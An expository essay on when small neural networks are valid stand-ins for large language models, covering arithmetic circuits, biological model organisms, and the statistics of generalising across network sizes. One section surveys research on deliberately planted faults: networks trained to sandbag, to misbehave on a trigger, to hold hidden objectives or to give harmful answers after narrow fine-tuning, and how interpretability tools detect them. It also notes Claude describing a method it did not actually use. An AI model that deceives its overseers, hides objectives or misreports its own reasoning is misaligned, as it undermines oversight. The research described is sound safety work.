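Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for circles in three language models with between 6 and 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They gave the networks every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three represented a number $a$ by its size together with its position on several circles,

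$$\left[\,a,\;\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\;\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \qquad\text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100$$

which the researchers call a helix because the numbers go round the circles while also advancing along a line. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with $T = 10$, a network would combine six tenths of a turn with nine tenths. That makes one and a half turns and ends at the position for numbers that end in 5. On the circle with $T = 100$, the result is 95 hundredths of a turn.

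To test whether the networks use this representation, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with one number replaced, then put a helix for the original number back into the network's internal state. This restored 7.21 units of the original answer's score advantage, compared with 8.34 when they put back everything the network had computed for that number. They concluded that MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices into a helix for the sum, and that later MLPs turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the trigonometric step. They also accept that the rotation might be only one of several methods the networks use, especially in Llama 3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had a weaker effect.

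Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about almost the same networks. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 networks of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found that the networks do arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than with a single algorithm or a memorized table. One neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of all the answers in that range, other neurons raise the scores of other sets of answers, and the correct answer, 158, ends up with the highest score. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

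Good performance required only about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and late layers, and a computer program could match 91 per cent of these to a rule. Switching off all the neurons that follow one rule cut accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applies, and by less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues think circles are only part of this mechanism.

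The two studies share two networks, so at least part of their disagreement must be about how to describe what the networks do. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 follows a rule, but it could also be detecting one position on a circle of ten. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 is harder to fit into the rotation account, though a circle with a long period could produce something like it. The studies still disagree about whether the parts work together. In the rotation account, the layers build one representation of the sum and then read it, whereas in the other account, the contributions of separate rules to the answer are added together.

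The way Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds has something in common with both accounts. Given 36 + 59, it follows two paths at once. One produces a rough total near 92, and the other finds the exact last digit using something like a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. Like the adding network, Claude uses a cycle, here of ten, but it relies on a table instead of trigonometry. The same table entry is active in other contexts, such as when Claude predicts the year of a journal volume from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

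The findings above concern ordinary sums, which don't wrap round as the small network's sums did. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1-8B on questions about months, where the count returns to January after December. It found that to work out the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. Although language models represent the months on a circle, the model does not find the answer by moving halfway round it, as the small network's method might suggest.

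Their best evidence comes from copying the relevant part of the network's internal state from one run into another. When they copied it from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the network tended to output "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the network tended to output 14 and never output a month. The network also represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, whereas a true rotation on a circle of twelve would have merged them, because both lead to September.

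Llama does use circles to add, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than months. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. Different groups of these neurons handle different periods, and the network uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. This looks more like the orderly mechanism Kantamneni and Tegmark describe than a set of unrelated rules. However, Feucht's team had to exaggerate the circles tenfold to steer the network's answers reliably, which suggests that other parts contribute too.

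Networks trained on clock arithmetic are therefore not the only ones that use circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that some periodic structure is universal in how language models represent numbers. It also finds that a more orderly arrangement, in which simple boundaries can separate groups of numbers, depends on the data, the design and the training method. Even in networks trained only to add, how the text was split into pieces determined whether periodic structure appeared.

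It is less clear whether language models also replace memorized answers with a compact procedure during training, as the adding network did. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a comparable change in Pythia-6.9B and didn't find one. Its rules built up gradually and accounted for most of its arithmetic at every stage the researchers examined. The earliest stage was step 23,000 of 143,000, when the network could already do arithmetic fairly well, so it may have memorized answers before then. So far, the sudden switch from memorized answers to a procedure is a finding about small networks trained for a long time on few examples.

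### How far each finding held

| Finding | How researchers checked large networks | What held | What did not hold or is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rates | Full training runs with copied settings, up to 6.7 billion parameters | Copied rates worked well under the new scaling | Weight decay and dropout need separate tuning |
| Induction heads | Observation up to 13 billion parameters, deletion up to 7 billion | The heads form early in training | Other heads matter more for learning a task from examples |
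| Circles for addition | Observation and intervention, mostly at 6 to 8 billion parameters | Circles take part in addition | Circles don't follow the cycle of the task, and the trigonometric step is unconfirmed |

Only the engineers used a small network to settle a question about a large one without investigating the large one first. They could do this because they had a theory of what changes with width, and because a bad learning rate is soon obvious when the loss climbs. For induction heads and addition, the conclusions that have lasted came from checking the large networks directly, which is the simplest of the routes that Levy and Currie describe. Researchers learned from the small networks what to look for. Without the addition network, they might have taken much longer to look for circles in how a language model represents numbers.

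There is no such warning when a belief about a mechanism is mistaken. Two groups gave different accounts of how GPT-J does addition, and both could predict much of what happened when they interfered with it. Extrapolating a trend from networks of several sizes is safer than extrapolating from one. Yin and Steinhardt found that function vector heads matter more in larger networks only by comparing sizes; in their 70-million-parameter network, both types of head mattered about equally. But even the 70-billion-parameter Llama has only a fourteenth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4.

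## Selection, standardisation and deliberate construction

Researchers first traced circles and induction heads in networks for which somebody had chosen the task, cleaned up the data and left out everything else, so these networks are not a random sample. Biologists do much the same with animals and have argued for decades about the drawbacks. A laboratory can make a specimen unrepresentative by picking an unusual one, removing the variety found among its relatives, or deliberately giving it a fault.

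### Convenient animals and readable tasks

Jessica Bolker argued in *Model systems in developmental biology* (1995) that the species developmental biologists use are a small and biased sample. Biologists choose species for practical reasons, but the practical traits tend to come with particular ways of developing. One bias is towards species whose development is rapid and highly canalised, meaning that it reaches nearly the same result despite disturbances. Such species suit researchers who need many similar embryos quickly. Bolker thought these biases also affected biologists' views of how development works and which aspects of it matter. Someone who had studied only canalised species might well conclude that an animal's surroundings have little effect on the body it grows.

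She and the biologist Rudolf Raff later extended the argument. They said that organisms chosen for easy experiments tend to lack features that are common in the living world, such as complex life cycles and some forms of plasticity, the ability of the same genes to produce different bodies in different surroundings. Findings from these organisms may hold only for other species that lack the same features. (There are exceptions. Some water fleas, a group on the NIH's list, grow helmets when they detect predators.)

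The way biologists choose organisms does little to correct this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces twenty criteria that researchers compiled from scientists' own accounts. They include ease of supply, cost, previous use and available techniques, but only two, comparative potential and translational potential, directly concern what the organism can show about other species. In the journal *Genetics* in 2010, articles on the less convenient species outside the official list made up a quarter of the total but three quarters of the biodiversity. Bolker (2014), in *Model species in evo-devo*, describes the choice as a balance between representation and accessibility, and suggests that the standard species may not be enough for questions about how development evolves.

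Studying networks trained on modular addition is like studying a species whose embryos develop quickly and are canalised, meaning that they develop in much the same way despite genetic and environmental variation. Networks learn the task with little compute, and training from different seeds usually leads to similar solutions. This makes the task convenient to study, but it also means that the agreement among these networks probably overstates how much networks agree on less tidy tasks.

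Another bias can enter after training, because researchers are more likely to publish an explanation than a failed attempt at one. Suppose that one trained network in five has a tidy solution, and that researchers manage to explain 90 per cent of the tidy networks but only 10 per cent of the messy ones. The share of tidy networks among those with an explanation is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

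If four fifths of networks didn't learn tidy solutions, but most published explanations covered the ones that did, someone who read all the explanations would think that tidy solutions were the norm. Nobody seems to know the real proportions. Language models give some reason to suspect such a bias, since researchers still disagree about how much of the models' arithmetic depends on circular representations of numbers.

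Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing tasks before they know whether the solutions will be readable, and by reporting how many networks they failed to explain. The bias matters less for claims that something is possible, because one network is enough to prove them.

### Standard strains and clean data

Besides breeding standard strains, biologists standardise the animals' surroundings, down to the size of the cages. In their 2020 book, Ankeny and Leonelli call the result a form of "placelessness", and accept that the animals may bear little resemblance to their wild relatives. In a 2022 review of the book, Bolker objects that Ankeny and Leonelli don't discuss how this affects what the animals can teach us about biology outside the laboratory. She thinks this standardisation severely undermines the animals' value for medicine, because people vary a great deal and their environments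 affect them.

A result can be highly repeatable and still be a poor guide to other animals. Suppose that the average effect of a drug varies between strains of mice with a standard deviation of 1, and that its effect on individual mice within a strain varies by the same amount. A laboratory tests 40 mice from one strain. Its estimate for that strain has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.16, so a second laboratory with the same strain will get nearly the same answer. As an estimate of the average across all strains, however, its typical error is

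$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{40}} \approx 1.01, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{40}} \approx 0.39$$

for five mice from each of eight strains. Testing a thousand more mice from the original strain would hardly help.

Some biologists are now putting variety back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical researchers have re-exposed laboratory mice to microbes in the hope that results will carry over better to patients, and neuroscientists are giving animals richer surroundings so that they behave more naturally. The philosopher Nedah Nemati warns that these richer surroundings need equipment and standards of their own, which again influence what an animal can do.

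Manipulating an animal may make it more representative, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Developmental Biology* describes as largely overlooked. "Humanised" mice are a plausible example. Researchers breed mice with weakened immune systems and give them human cells or tissue, which makes the mice less natural but can make them a better guide to the human immune system.

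The adding network is trained under tightly controlled conditions. Every input has the same format, every answer in the training data is correct, each sum appears equally often, and the network learns no other task. Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder is similar, since its features occur independently and with equal frequency. In ordinary text, by contrast, a few words are far more common than the rest, related facts tend to appear together, and some statements are wrong.

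Training a network on a single task can hide phenomena. Llama 3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. A network that only ever adds numbers modulo 113 couldn't have revealed this sharing, because it has no other task that could use the same neurons. Training that network from fifty random seeds wouldn't help, because the resulting networks would be like fifty mice from one strain. Changing the task, data or design is more like changing the strain.

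Restoring variety is easier with networks than with mice, because researchers can add one complication at a time. They could include some wrong answers, make some sums more common than others, or add a second task, and check after each change whether the circles still form. The network in *Assign and Add* is a step in this direction, since modular addition is only part of its task and the expected waves still appear. There is little point in searching a language model for a mechanism that disappears as soon as the data contain a few errors.

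### Exemplars, surrogates and induced disease

In 2009 Bolker distinguished two uses of laboratory organisms. An exemplar represents a larger group, as the zebrafish does when biologists use it to study how vertebrate embryos develop. A surrogate substitutes for a specific target that is hard to study directly. Biologists use mice in both ways, as exemplars of vertebrates and as surrogates for human patients.

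The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an organism used as a surrogate has to respond to an intervention as its target would, but only in the process under study. Using a species as an exemplar raises the harder question of whether any one species can represent a whole class. A mouse could therefore be a good surrogate for people in tests of one drug but a poor exemplar of mammals.

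Bolker was writing about organisms, but the distinction also fits some of the small networks described earlier. The 40-million-parameter network that Yang and colleagues used to choose a learning rate was a surrogate for one particular 6.7-billion-parameter network. It only had to respond to changes in the learning rate as the large one would. The adding network is a candidate exemplar when people use it to illustrate how transformers learn.

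Medical researchers often give a surrogate the condition they want to study, for instance by altering a gene. They may not know its cause in people, so they frequently reproduce only its symptoms. Researchers can't reproduce all of schizophrenia in a mouse, but they can measure related traits such as poor working memory. This is useful for screening treatments, but a drug might relieve the symptom in mice by acting on a cause that human patients don't have. Bolker points to the "unknown unknowns" in any surrogate, since researchers can't be sure which features they needed to include.

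(Researchers sometimes want the opposite. Naked mole rats are useful in cancer research because they resist the disease, and studying that resistance has also taught biologists about ageing and pain.)

### Networks with a planted fault

AI researchers have borrowed the phrase "model organism" for networks that they deliberately train to misbehave. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the case for this research in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). They worried about systems that deceive the people training them, but had almost no strong examples to study, so they proposed to make some. The 2024 AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes the aim as finding out how misalignment occurs and whether researchers can remove it.

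Researchers have since made networks that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, or that misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input. In 2025 Turner and colleagues trained language models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Such networks also start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports results for three networks trained on these subjects. Each gave eight answers to each of 168 questions from outside its training subject. The medical and sports networks each gave misaligned answers 27 per cent of the time, and the financial network did so 35 per cent of the time.

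In Ankeny and Leonelli's account, researchers use a model organism to study the whole organism and to learn about a wide range of others. A network with a planted fault is also called a model organism, but researchers usually use it to study that fault. This makes it closer to a mouse with an induced disease, and so to a surrogate. One reader of *Model Organisms of Misalignment* suggested that "demonstrations of misalignment" might have been a better name.

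These networks are also often not small. Turner and colleagues' 7- and 8-billion-parameter networks are over 30,000 times the size of the adding network, and researchers understand them far less well. Calling both "model organisms" can therefore confuse readers. Researchers can trace almost everything the adding network does, which makes it useful, while a network with a planted fault is useful because they know one thing about it in advance.

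Hubinger and colleagues accept that their specimens can be more or less realistic. At one extreme, researchers train the fault in directly, which shows only that a network can have it. At the other, the fault appears even though the developers tried to prevent it, which is evidence that it could happen in practice. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to measure how far away a failure is by how much unrealistic steering they needed to produce it. In the discussion of their proposal, a reader called such steering "spoonfeeding" and argued that experiments with any amount of it aren't very informative about what a network would do without it.

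### Traces of narrow training

A planted fault may also differ from a natural one in how easily researchers can find it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 networks fine-tuned for narrow purposes from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six came from Turner and colleagues' work on bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

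The researchers ran each fine-tuned network and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original's internal numbers $h$ from the fine-tuned network's, then averaged the result over all the texts $x_i$, separately for each of the first five positions $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\Bigl(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\Bigr)$$

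When the researchers translated these averages into words, 20 to 80 per cent of the top twenty words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the network. That share should have been small if fine-tuning had affected only the relevant subject. The researchers also scaled up the averages and added them back into the networks' internal states. When the network trained on risky financial advice was then asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started recommending high-growth stocks.

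A language model given the translated words, the altered answers and five questions to put to the networks identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. Without the words and answers, it did so in 39 per cent, even with fifty questions. Networks that had been through ordinary chat training showed little or no such trace. A tool that does well on narrowly trained networks may therefore be detecting a side effect of that training that a naturally occurring fault wouldn't have.

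Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example concerned the same subject, so a network could lower its loss by always representing that subject. When they removed the trace, the networks they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting. The result for the third was unclear because almost any such change disrupted that network.

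Adding variety helped here as well. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Even a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the detective no longer did well. But the networks also learned the false facts less firmly, especially one of the three tested. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

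### The lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much depends on the way researchers plant a behaviour. Starting from two language models of about a billion parameters, OLMo and Gemma, they trained 61 networks to have one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, or mentioning submarines in any military context.

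The researchers used seven training methods. Six used three types of data, each on its own and then mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The types were example conversations, documents that mention the quirk indirectly, and pairs of answers, where training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The seventh method was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the researchers could work the quirk into a stage of the original training instead of adding it afterwards.

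A strong quirk might be easier to find than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until networks with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the version with the more realistic training. The researchers also checked that the quirks rarely appeared in unrelated answers, and left out of the main results a group of submarine networks whose ordinary answers revealed too much about their quirk.

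They then tried four interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's internal numbers. The tools' scores differed greatly between networks with the same quirk. The training methods that made a quirk easiest to find also depended on the quirk, the tool and the original language model, so no simple correction would fix the scores.

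The researchers made 96 more networks by distilling quirky teachers of one design into students of the other. The quirks in these students were much harder to find.

| How the network got its quirk | Average success of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, quirk built into an original training stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
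| Distillation, teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

Mixing in unrelated data hid the quirk less reliably than Minder and colleagues' results suggest. Across eight comparisons using the activation oracle on OLMo networks, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. Submarine networks trained on synthetic data were harder to read than those trained on data from existing collections, although they showed the quirk equally often.

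By contrast, the order of the training data had little effect when the researchers retrained the cake networks with two new orders. This check is weakened by the fact that the cake quirk was already hard to detect with the study's tools. The study has two other main limits: a billion-parameter network may be too small for sophisticated misbehaviour, and a quirk such as a fondness for submarines may not leave the same traces as deception.

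Some of the differences may come from damage that training did to the networks' other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 19 of the OLMo networks. Two cake networks showed their quirk equally often, but one kept repeating itself when asked ordinary questions. Across the 19, a simple tool that translates internal numbers into words worked better on networks that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). It also worked better on networks that could still chat well.

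Wang and colleagues found similar damage in 80 networks from another group, which had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught them to answer only yes or no. Their chat quality had fallen to about 86 and the naturalness of their written reasoning to about 47, on a scale where the undamaged language model scores 100. Retraining them on pairs of answers repaired much of this. Wang and colleagues also reviewed eleven earlier projects and found that all had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully reported whether the network could still hold an ordinary conversation.

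They propose judging such networks by whether they keep their general abilities and produce natural outputs, as well as by whether they show the fault. One way to improve a damaged network is to move its weights part of the way back towards the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{faulty}}$$

At $q = 1$ the network has the full fault and all the damage, and at $q = 0$ it has neither. The researchers looked for a value in between that keeps enough of the fault. They tried this on more realistic networks that they had trained to show biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Using an intermediate value preserved more of the networks' abilities and made their outputs more natural.

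Narrow training can leave an obvious trace that makes a planted fault easier to find, but the same training can also cause damage that makes the fault harder to read. A researcher therefore can't allow for the artificial test simply by marking down a tool's score.

### The case for artificial specimens

Hubinger and colleagues' best argument for planting faults is that researchers know the faults are there, just as they know what a compiled transformer computes. If a tool finds no deception in an ordinary language model, nobody can tell whether the tool failed or there was nothing to find. If it fails to find a planted fault, researchers know it missed something. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which four teams investigated a network without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it.

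Building a fault, instead of waiting for one to appear, also lets researchers vary its causes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest charting which training conditions produce a failure and which don't. They also suggest making many networks that behave well in training but act against their users afterwards, then trying to train the bad behaviour away. If that always worked, it would be some evidence that such behaviour is unlikely to arise in practice, though they didn't expect it to work.

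The spoonfeeding objection doesn't defeat this defence, because it concerns a different claim. Training a network to deceive people provides little evidence of how often networks become deceptive without such training. It can still show whether a particular tool can detect the deception, provided that the deception leaves traces like those of the naturally arising kind. Minder and colleagues' results call that condition into question, and knowing what the network was trained to do doesn't ensure that it holds.

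Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on networks made in many different ways, including distilled ones, and matching how strongly the networks show the behaviour. This resembles testing a drug on eight strains of mice instead of one. In their experiments, the training method mattered much more than the order of the data, so a researcher would learn less from forty networks that differ only in data order than from a handful made by different methods.

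## Inferences a shared kind supports and does not support

Researchers can draw several conclusions from a small network, and some need much more evidence than others. The table starts with the least demanding. F is any property someone might find in a network, and the second column lists what each conclusion needs besides the small and large networks belonging to a shared kind.

| Conclusion from a small network | What else it needs |
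|---|---|
| Some trained networks do F | Nothing |
| A claim about all trained networks is false | Nothing |
| A method can't be trusted in general | A known right answer and a fair trial of the method |
| F is worth looking for in large networks | Some chance of success and a cheap enough search |
| An effect has the same direction in large networks | A reason to think that size doesn't reverse it |
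| An effect has the same size there | A law relating the effect to network size, or a reason why it stays constant |
| F is absent there | A reason to think that the small network would have F if the large ones did |
| Large networks are safe in some respect | Evidence of absence that covers every situation the networks will meet |

### One case is enough

The first two conclusions are about the kind itself, so any one member is enough to establish them, however unusual it is. For example, van der Wal and colleagues compared ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, and the loss spiked in two of the fifty runs. Those two runs show that this way of training a network can go wrong, even though the other 48 went smoothly.

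Disproving a general claim works the same way. For example, the adding network disproved the claim that no transformer can work out sums that weren't in its training data.

When a small network is a counterexample to a claim about all networks, a defender can always narrow the claim to large networks. But the defender then needs a reason why size should make the difference, which the original claim didn't require.

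### Testing a method against a known answer

Usually nobody knows the mechanism behind a language model's behaviour well enough to check what an interpretability method reports. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore made 86 small transformers with known mechanisms. They started from a mechanism specified in advance, usually a compiled transformer, and assigned each of its steps to a part of a new network. During training they copied internal values from one input's run into another's, in both the mechanism and the network, and penalised the network whenever it responded differently from the mechanism. They also penalised it if changing any unassigned part affected the output. Without this second penalty, a network could give all the right answers while unassigned parts still influenced its output.

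Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used this recipe in *MIB* to train a network with six layers of four attention heads to complete the sentence about Mary and John. They then used several methods to rank the network's internal connections by importance. Exact patching replaces the value passing along one connection with its value from a different sentence, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this for every connection. Faster methods estimate all these changes at once from the slope of the output.

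On the known-answer network, the score is the chance that a connection in the mechanism ranks above one outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing should give about 0.5. GPT-2 small has no known answer, so Mueller and colleagues kept only the top-ranked connections and measured how far the network's behaviour departed from normal, averaged over different numbers of connections kept.

| Method | Known-answer network (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
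|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast estimate | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Fast estimate in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching did worse than random on the small network but was the best method on GPT-2 small. The failure on the small network shows that exact patching isn't reliable in general, but not that it fails on larger networks. Its success on GPT-2 small is also less certain than it looks, because a set of connections can reproduce a behaviour without being the mechanism that normally produces it. On a Qwen network with half a billion parameters, exact patching again did worse than a random ranking, scoring 0.49 against 0.72.

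Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which would make the trial somewhat unfair. It also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss those that matter only in combination, and it would have that weakness on any network.

Gupta and colleagues describe their small networks as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that can't find the mechanism in a tiny network with one job won't find it in a state-of-the-art language model. This is right if large networks differ from small ones only by being harder to analyze. But in the same passage, they say they didn't test sparse autoencoders, which try to rewrite a network's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a long list, because their networks have too few features for such a test to mean much. Similarly, a method that asks a network to describe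 its own reasoning will fail on one that can't produce language, even if it might work on a larger one that can.

A test network may also have quirks that large networks lack. Gupta and colleagues found very small slopes in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to match the mechanism perfectly. They think this could explain why a fast estimate based on slopes did badly in their tests. A different value-swapping method that removes connections as it goes did much better, roughly the reverse of what Mueller and colleagues found. So one known-answer network is weak evidence about a method, even for small networks. Whether a failure carries over to large networks depends on whether they share its cause.

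There is some evidence that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made lists of 100 numbers, each by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and trained four designs of autoencoder to recover the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the numbers. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

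These lists of numbers came from a formula, not a network, so they are closer to Volterra's equations than to a fly. Korznikov and colleagues then turned to two real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and compared ordinary autoencoders with constrained ones whose key parts were fixed at or near random values. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable their features were, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how well researchers could use them to edit what the model knew. So even on real models, researchers can't use the usual scores to distinguish a meaningful set of features from a largely random one. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report that a larger artificial test reproduces several problems already seen on language models, including good reconstruction with poor features.

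### From a hint to a measurement

A finding can be worth looking for in large networks even if it probably isn't there. If the software already exists and the search takes an afternoon, a one-in-ten chance of success may be enough. Trott suggests starting with mechanisms that work directly on pieces of text and help to predict the next piece, since these would be useful in any language model.

A hint about what to look for in a network can come from a different kind of thing. Mueller and colleagues took one from school arithmetic and looked inside Llama 3.1-8B for a record of whether to carry the 1. In the best layer, changing the part they had identified altered the answer as predicted 65 per cent of the time. Belonging to the same kind may make a search more likely to succeed, but it isn't what justifies searching.

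Predicting the direction of an effect takes more evidence. Engineers who must choose between two collections of training text often train a small network on each, then use the text that produced the better one. They need to know only which text will produce the better large network, not how much better it will be. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses the term "decision accuracy" for how often the small and large networks agree on which text is better. Chance agreement would be 50%.

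Noise alone can make small experiments rank two collections in the wrong order. Suppose one collection is better by one point at both sizes, and each small network's score has a typical random error of one point. The difference between two scores has a typical error of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4 points, so the better collection scores higher in the small experiment only about 76 per cent of the time.

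How engineers train the small networks also matters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared rankings of training data from three small designs with rankings from large networks. The correlation was below 0.75 when the small networks were trained at standard learning rates, but above 0.92 at much smaller rates. The networks belonged to the same kind in both cases, so that can't explain why the rankings agreed more closely at the smaller rates.

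Predicting the size of an effect in a larger network usually requires knowing how the effect changes as networks grow, but predicting its direction is easier. *DataDecide* (2025) tested eight methods that extrapolate a trend across several network sizes. For the same amount of computing, none chose training data better than simply ranking the datasets by their results at one size.

Some quantities stay similar across network sizes. van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from Pythia's internal numbers and measured how compactly the classifiers could do this. For grammatical information, such as parts of speech, the final values were similar from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For information about meaning, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, networks above 100 million parameters did better by 5 to 10 percentage points. Someone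 with only a 70-million-parameter network could safely have applied its grammatical result to the larger networks, but not its result for meaning, and could not have learned this difference from that network alone.

### Absence and safety

Mueller and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1-8B on the same questions. GPT-2 small got 0 per cent of two-digit additions right and Llama got 96 per cent. On multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object they scored 6 and 92 per cent, and on easy school science questions 3 and 93 per cent. GPT-2 small did worse than guessing on the multiple-choice questions, presumably because it often didn't answer with one of the letters. But it scored 92 per cent on the Mary and John task, where Llama scored 71, so not every score rises with size.

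More small networks wouldn't have helped. All fifty Pythia runs scored no better than chance on a harder set of science questions, whereas Llama got 79 per cent right, although the two groups posed the questions differently. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the same difficulty in choosing training data. Small networks' accuracy is often noisy or at chance, so engineers need some other measurement.

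A small network's failure is weak evidence because one would expect it either way. Suppose there is an even chance that a large network has an ability, and that a small one would lack it with 95 per cent probability even if the large one had it. If the large one lacks the ability, assume that the small one certainly does too. After the small network fails, the chance that the large one also lacks the ability is

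$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.51$$

which is hardly different from the 0.5 at the start. Absence carries over when there is a reason for it that size doesn't remove. A network that reads at most 2,048 pieces of text at a time can't use anything earlier, however many parameters it has.

Safety is harder still to infer, because a safe network must never fail, or fail only very rarely, in all the situations it will meet. Suppose that a small network behaves well in 3,000 tests chosen at random from ordinary use. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 conversations. This estimate doesn't account for people who deliberately search for inputs that cause failures, or for anything that might change with the network's size.

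A small network may also be harmless only because it is incapable. If it can't keep track of a plan, it can't carry out a deceptive one, and a larger network may not have that limitation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that concentrating on very small networks could encourage methods that fail in settings that matter more for safety. Evidence of danger is easier to get, because a single small network that still misbehaves after safety training shows that the training doesn't always work.

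### How much repeated runs add

Researchers often train the same small network from many seeds to make a finding more secure. How much this helps depends on how alike the runs are. Suppose that some measured property varies across a class of networks with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two of the researcher's $n$ runs have correlation $\rho$. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a formula for the variance of the average of such runs, which rearranges to

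$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent runs would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent runs that the $n$ correlated ones are worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

When runs of one design differ only in seed, $\rho$ is the share of variation across the class that comes from differences between designs. The table uses an assumed value of 0.9.

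| Runs | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seeds of one design | 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.9) | 1.1 |
| 1 seed of each of 5 independent designs | 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 seeds of each of 5 independent designs | 5 × 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) | 5.5 |
| 10 seeds of each of 5 designs that correlate at 0.5 | 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.5) | 1.7 |

Fifty seeds of one design count as barely more than one case, and adding seeds could never raise that above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With five independent designs, one seed of each gives 5.0 cases, and the other 45 runs add only half a case. The last row is probably closer to the fifty Pythia runs, whose five sizes share a basic design and a collection of text, though nobody has measured the 0.5 used in that row.

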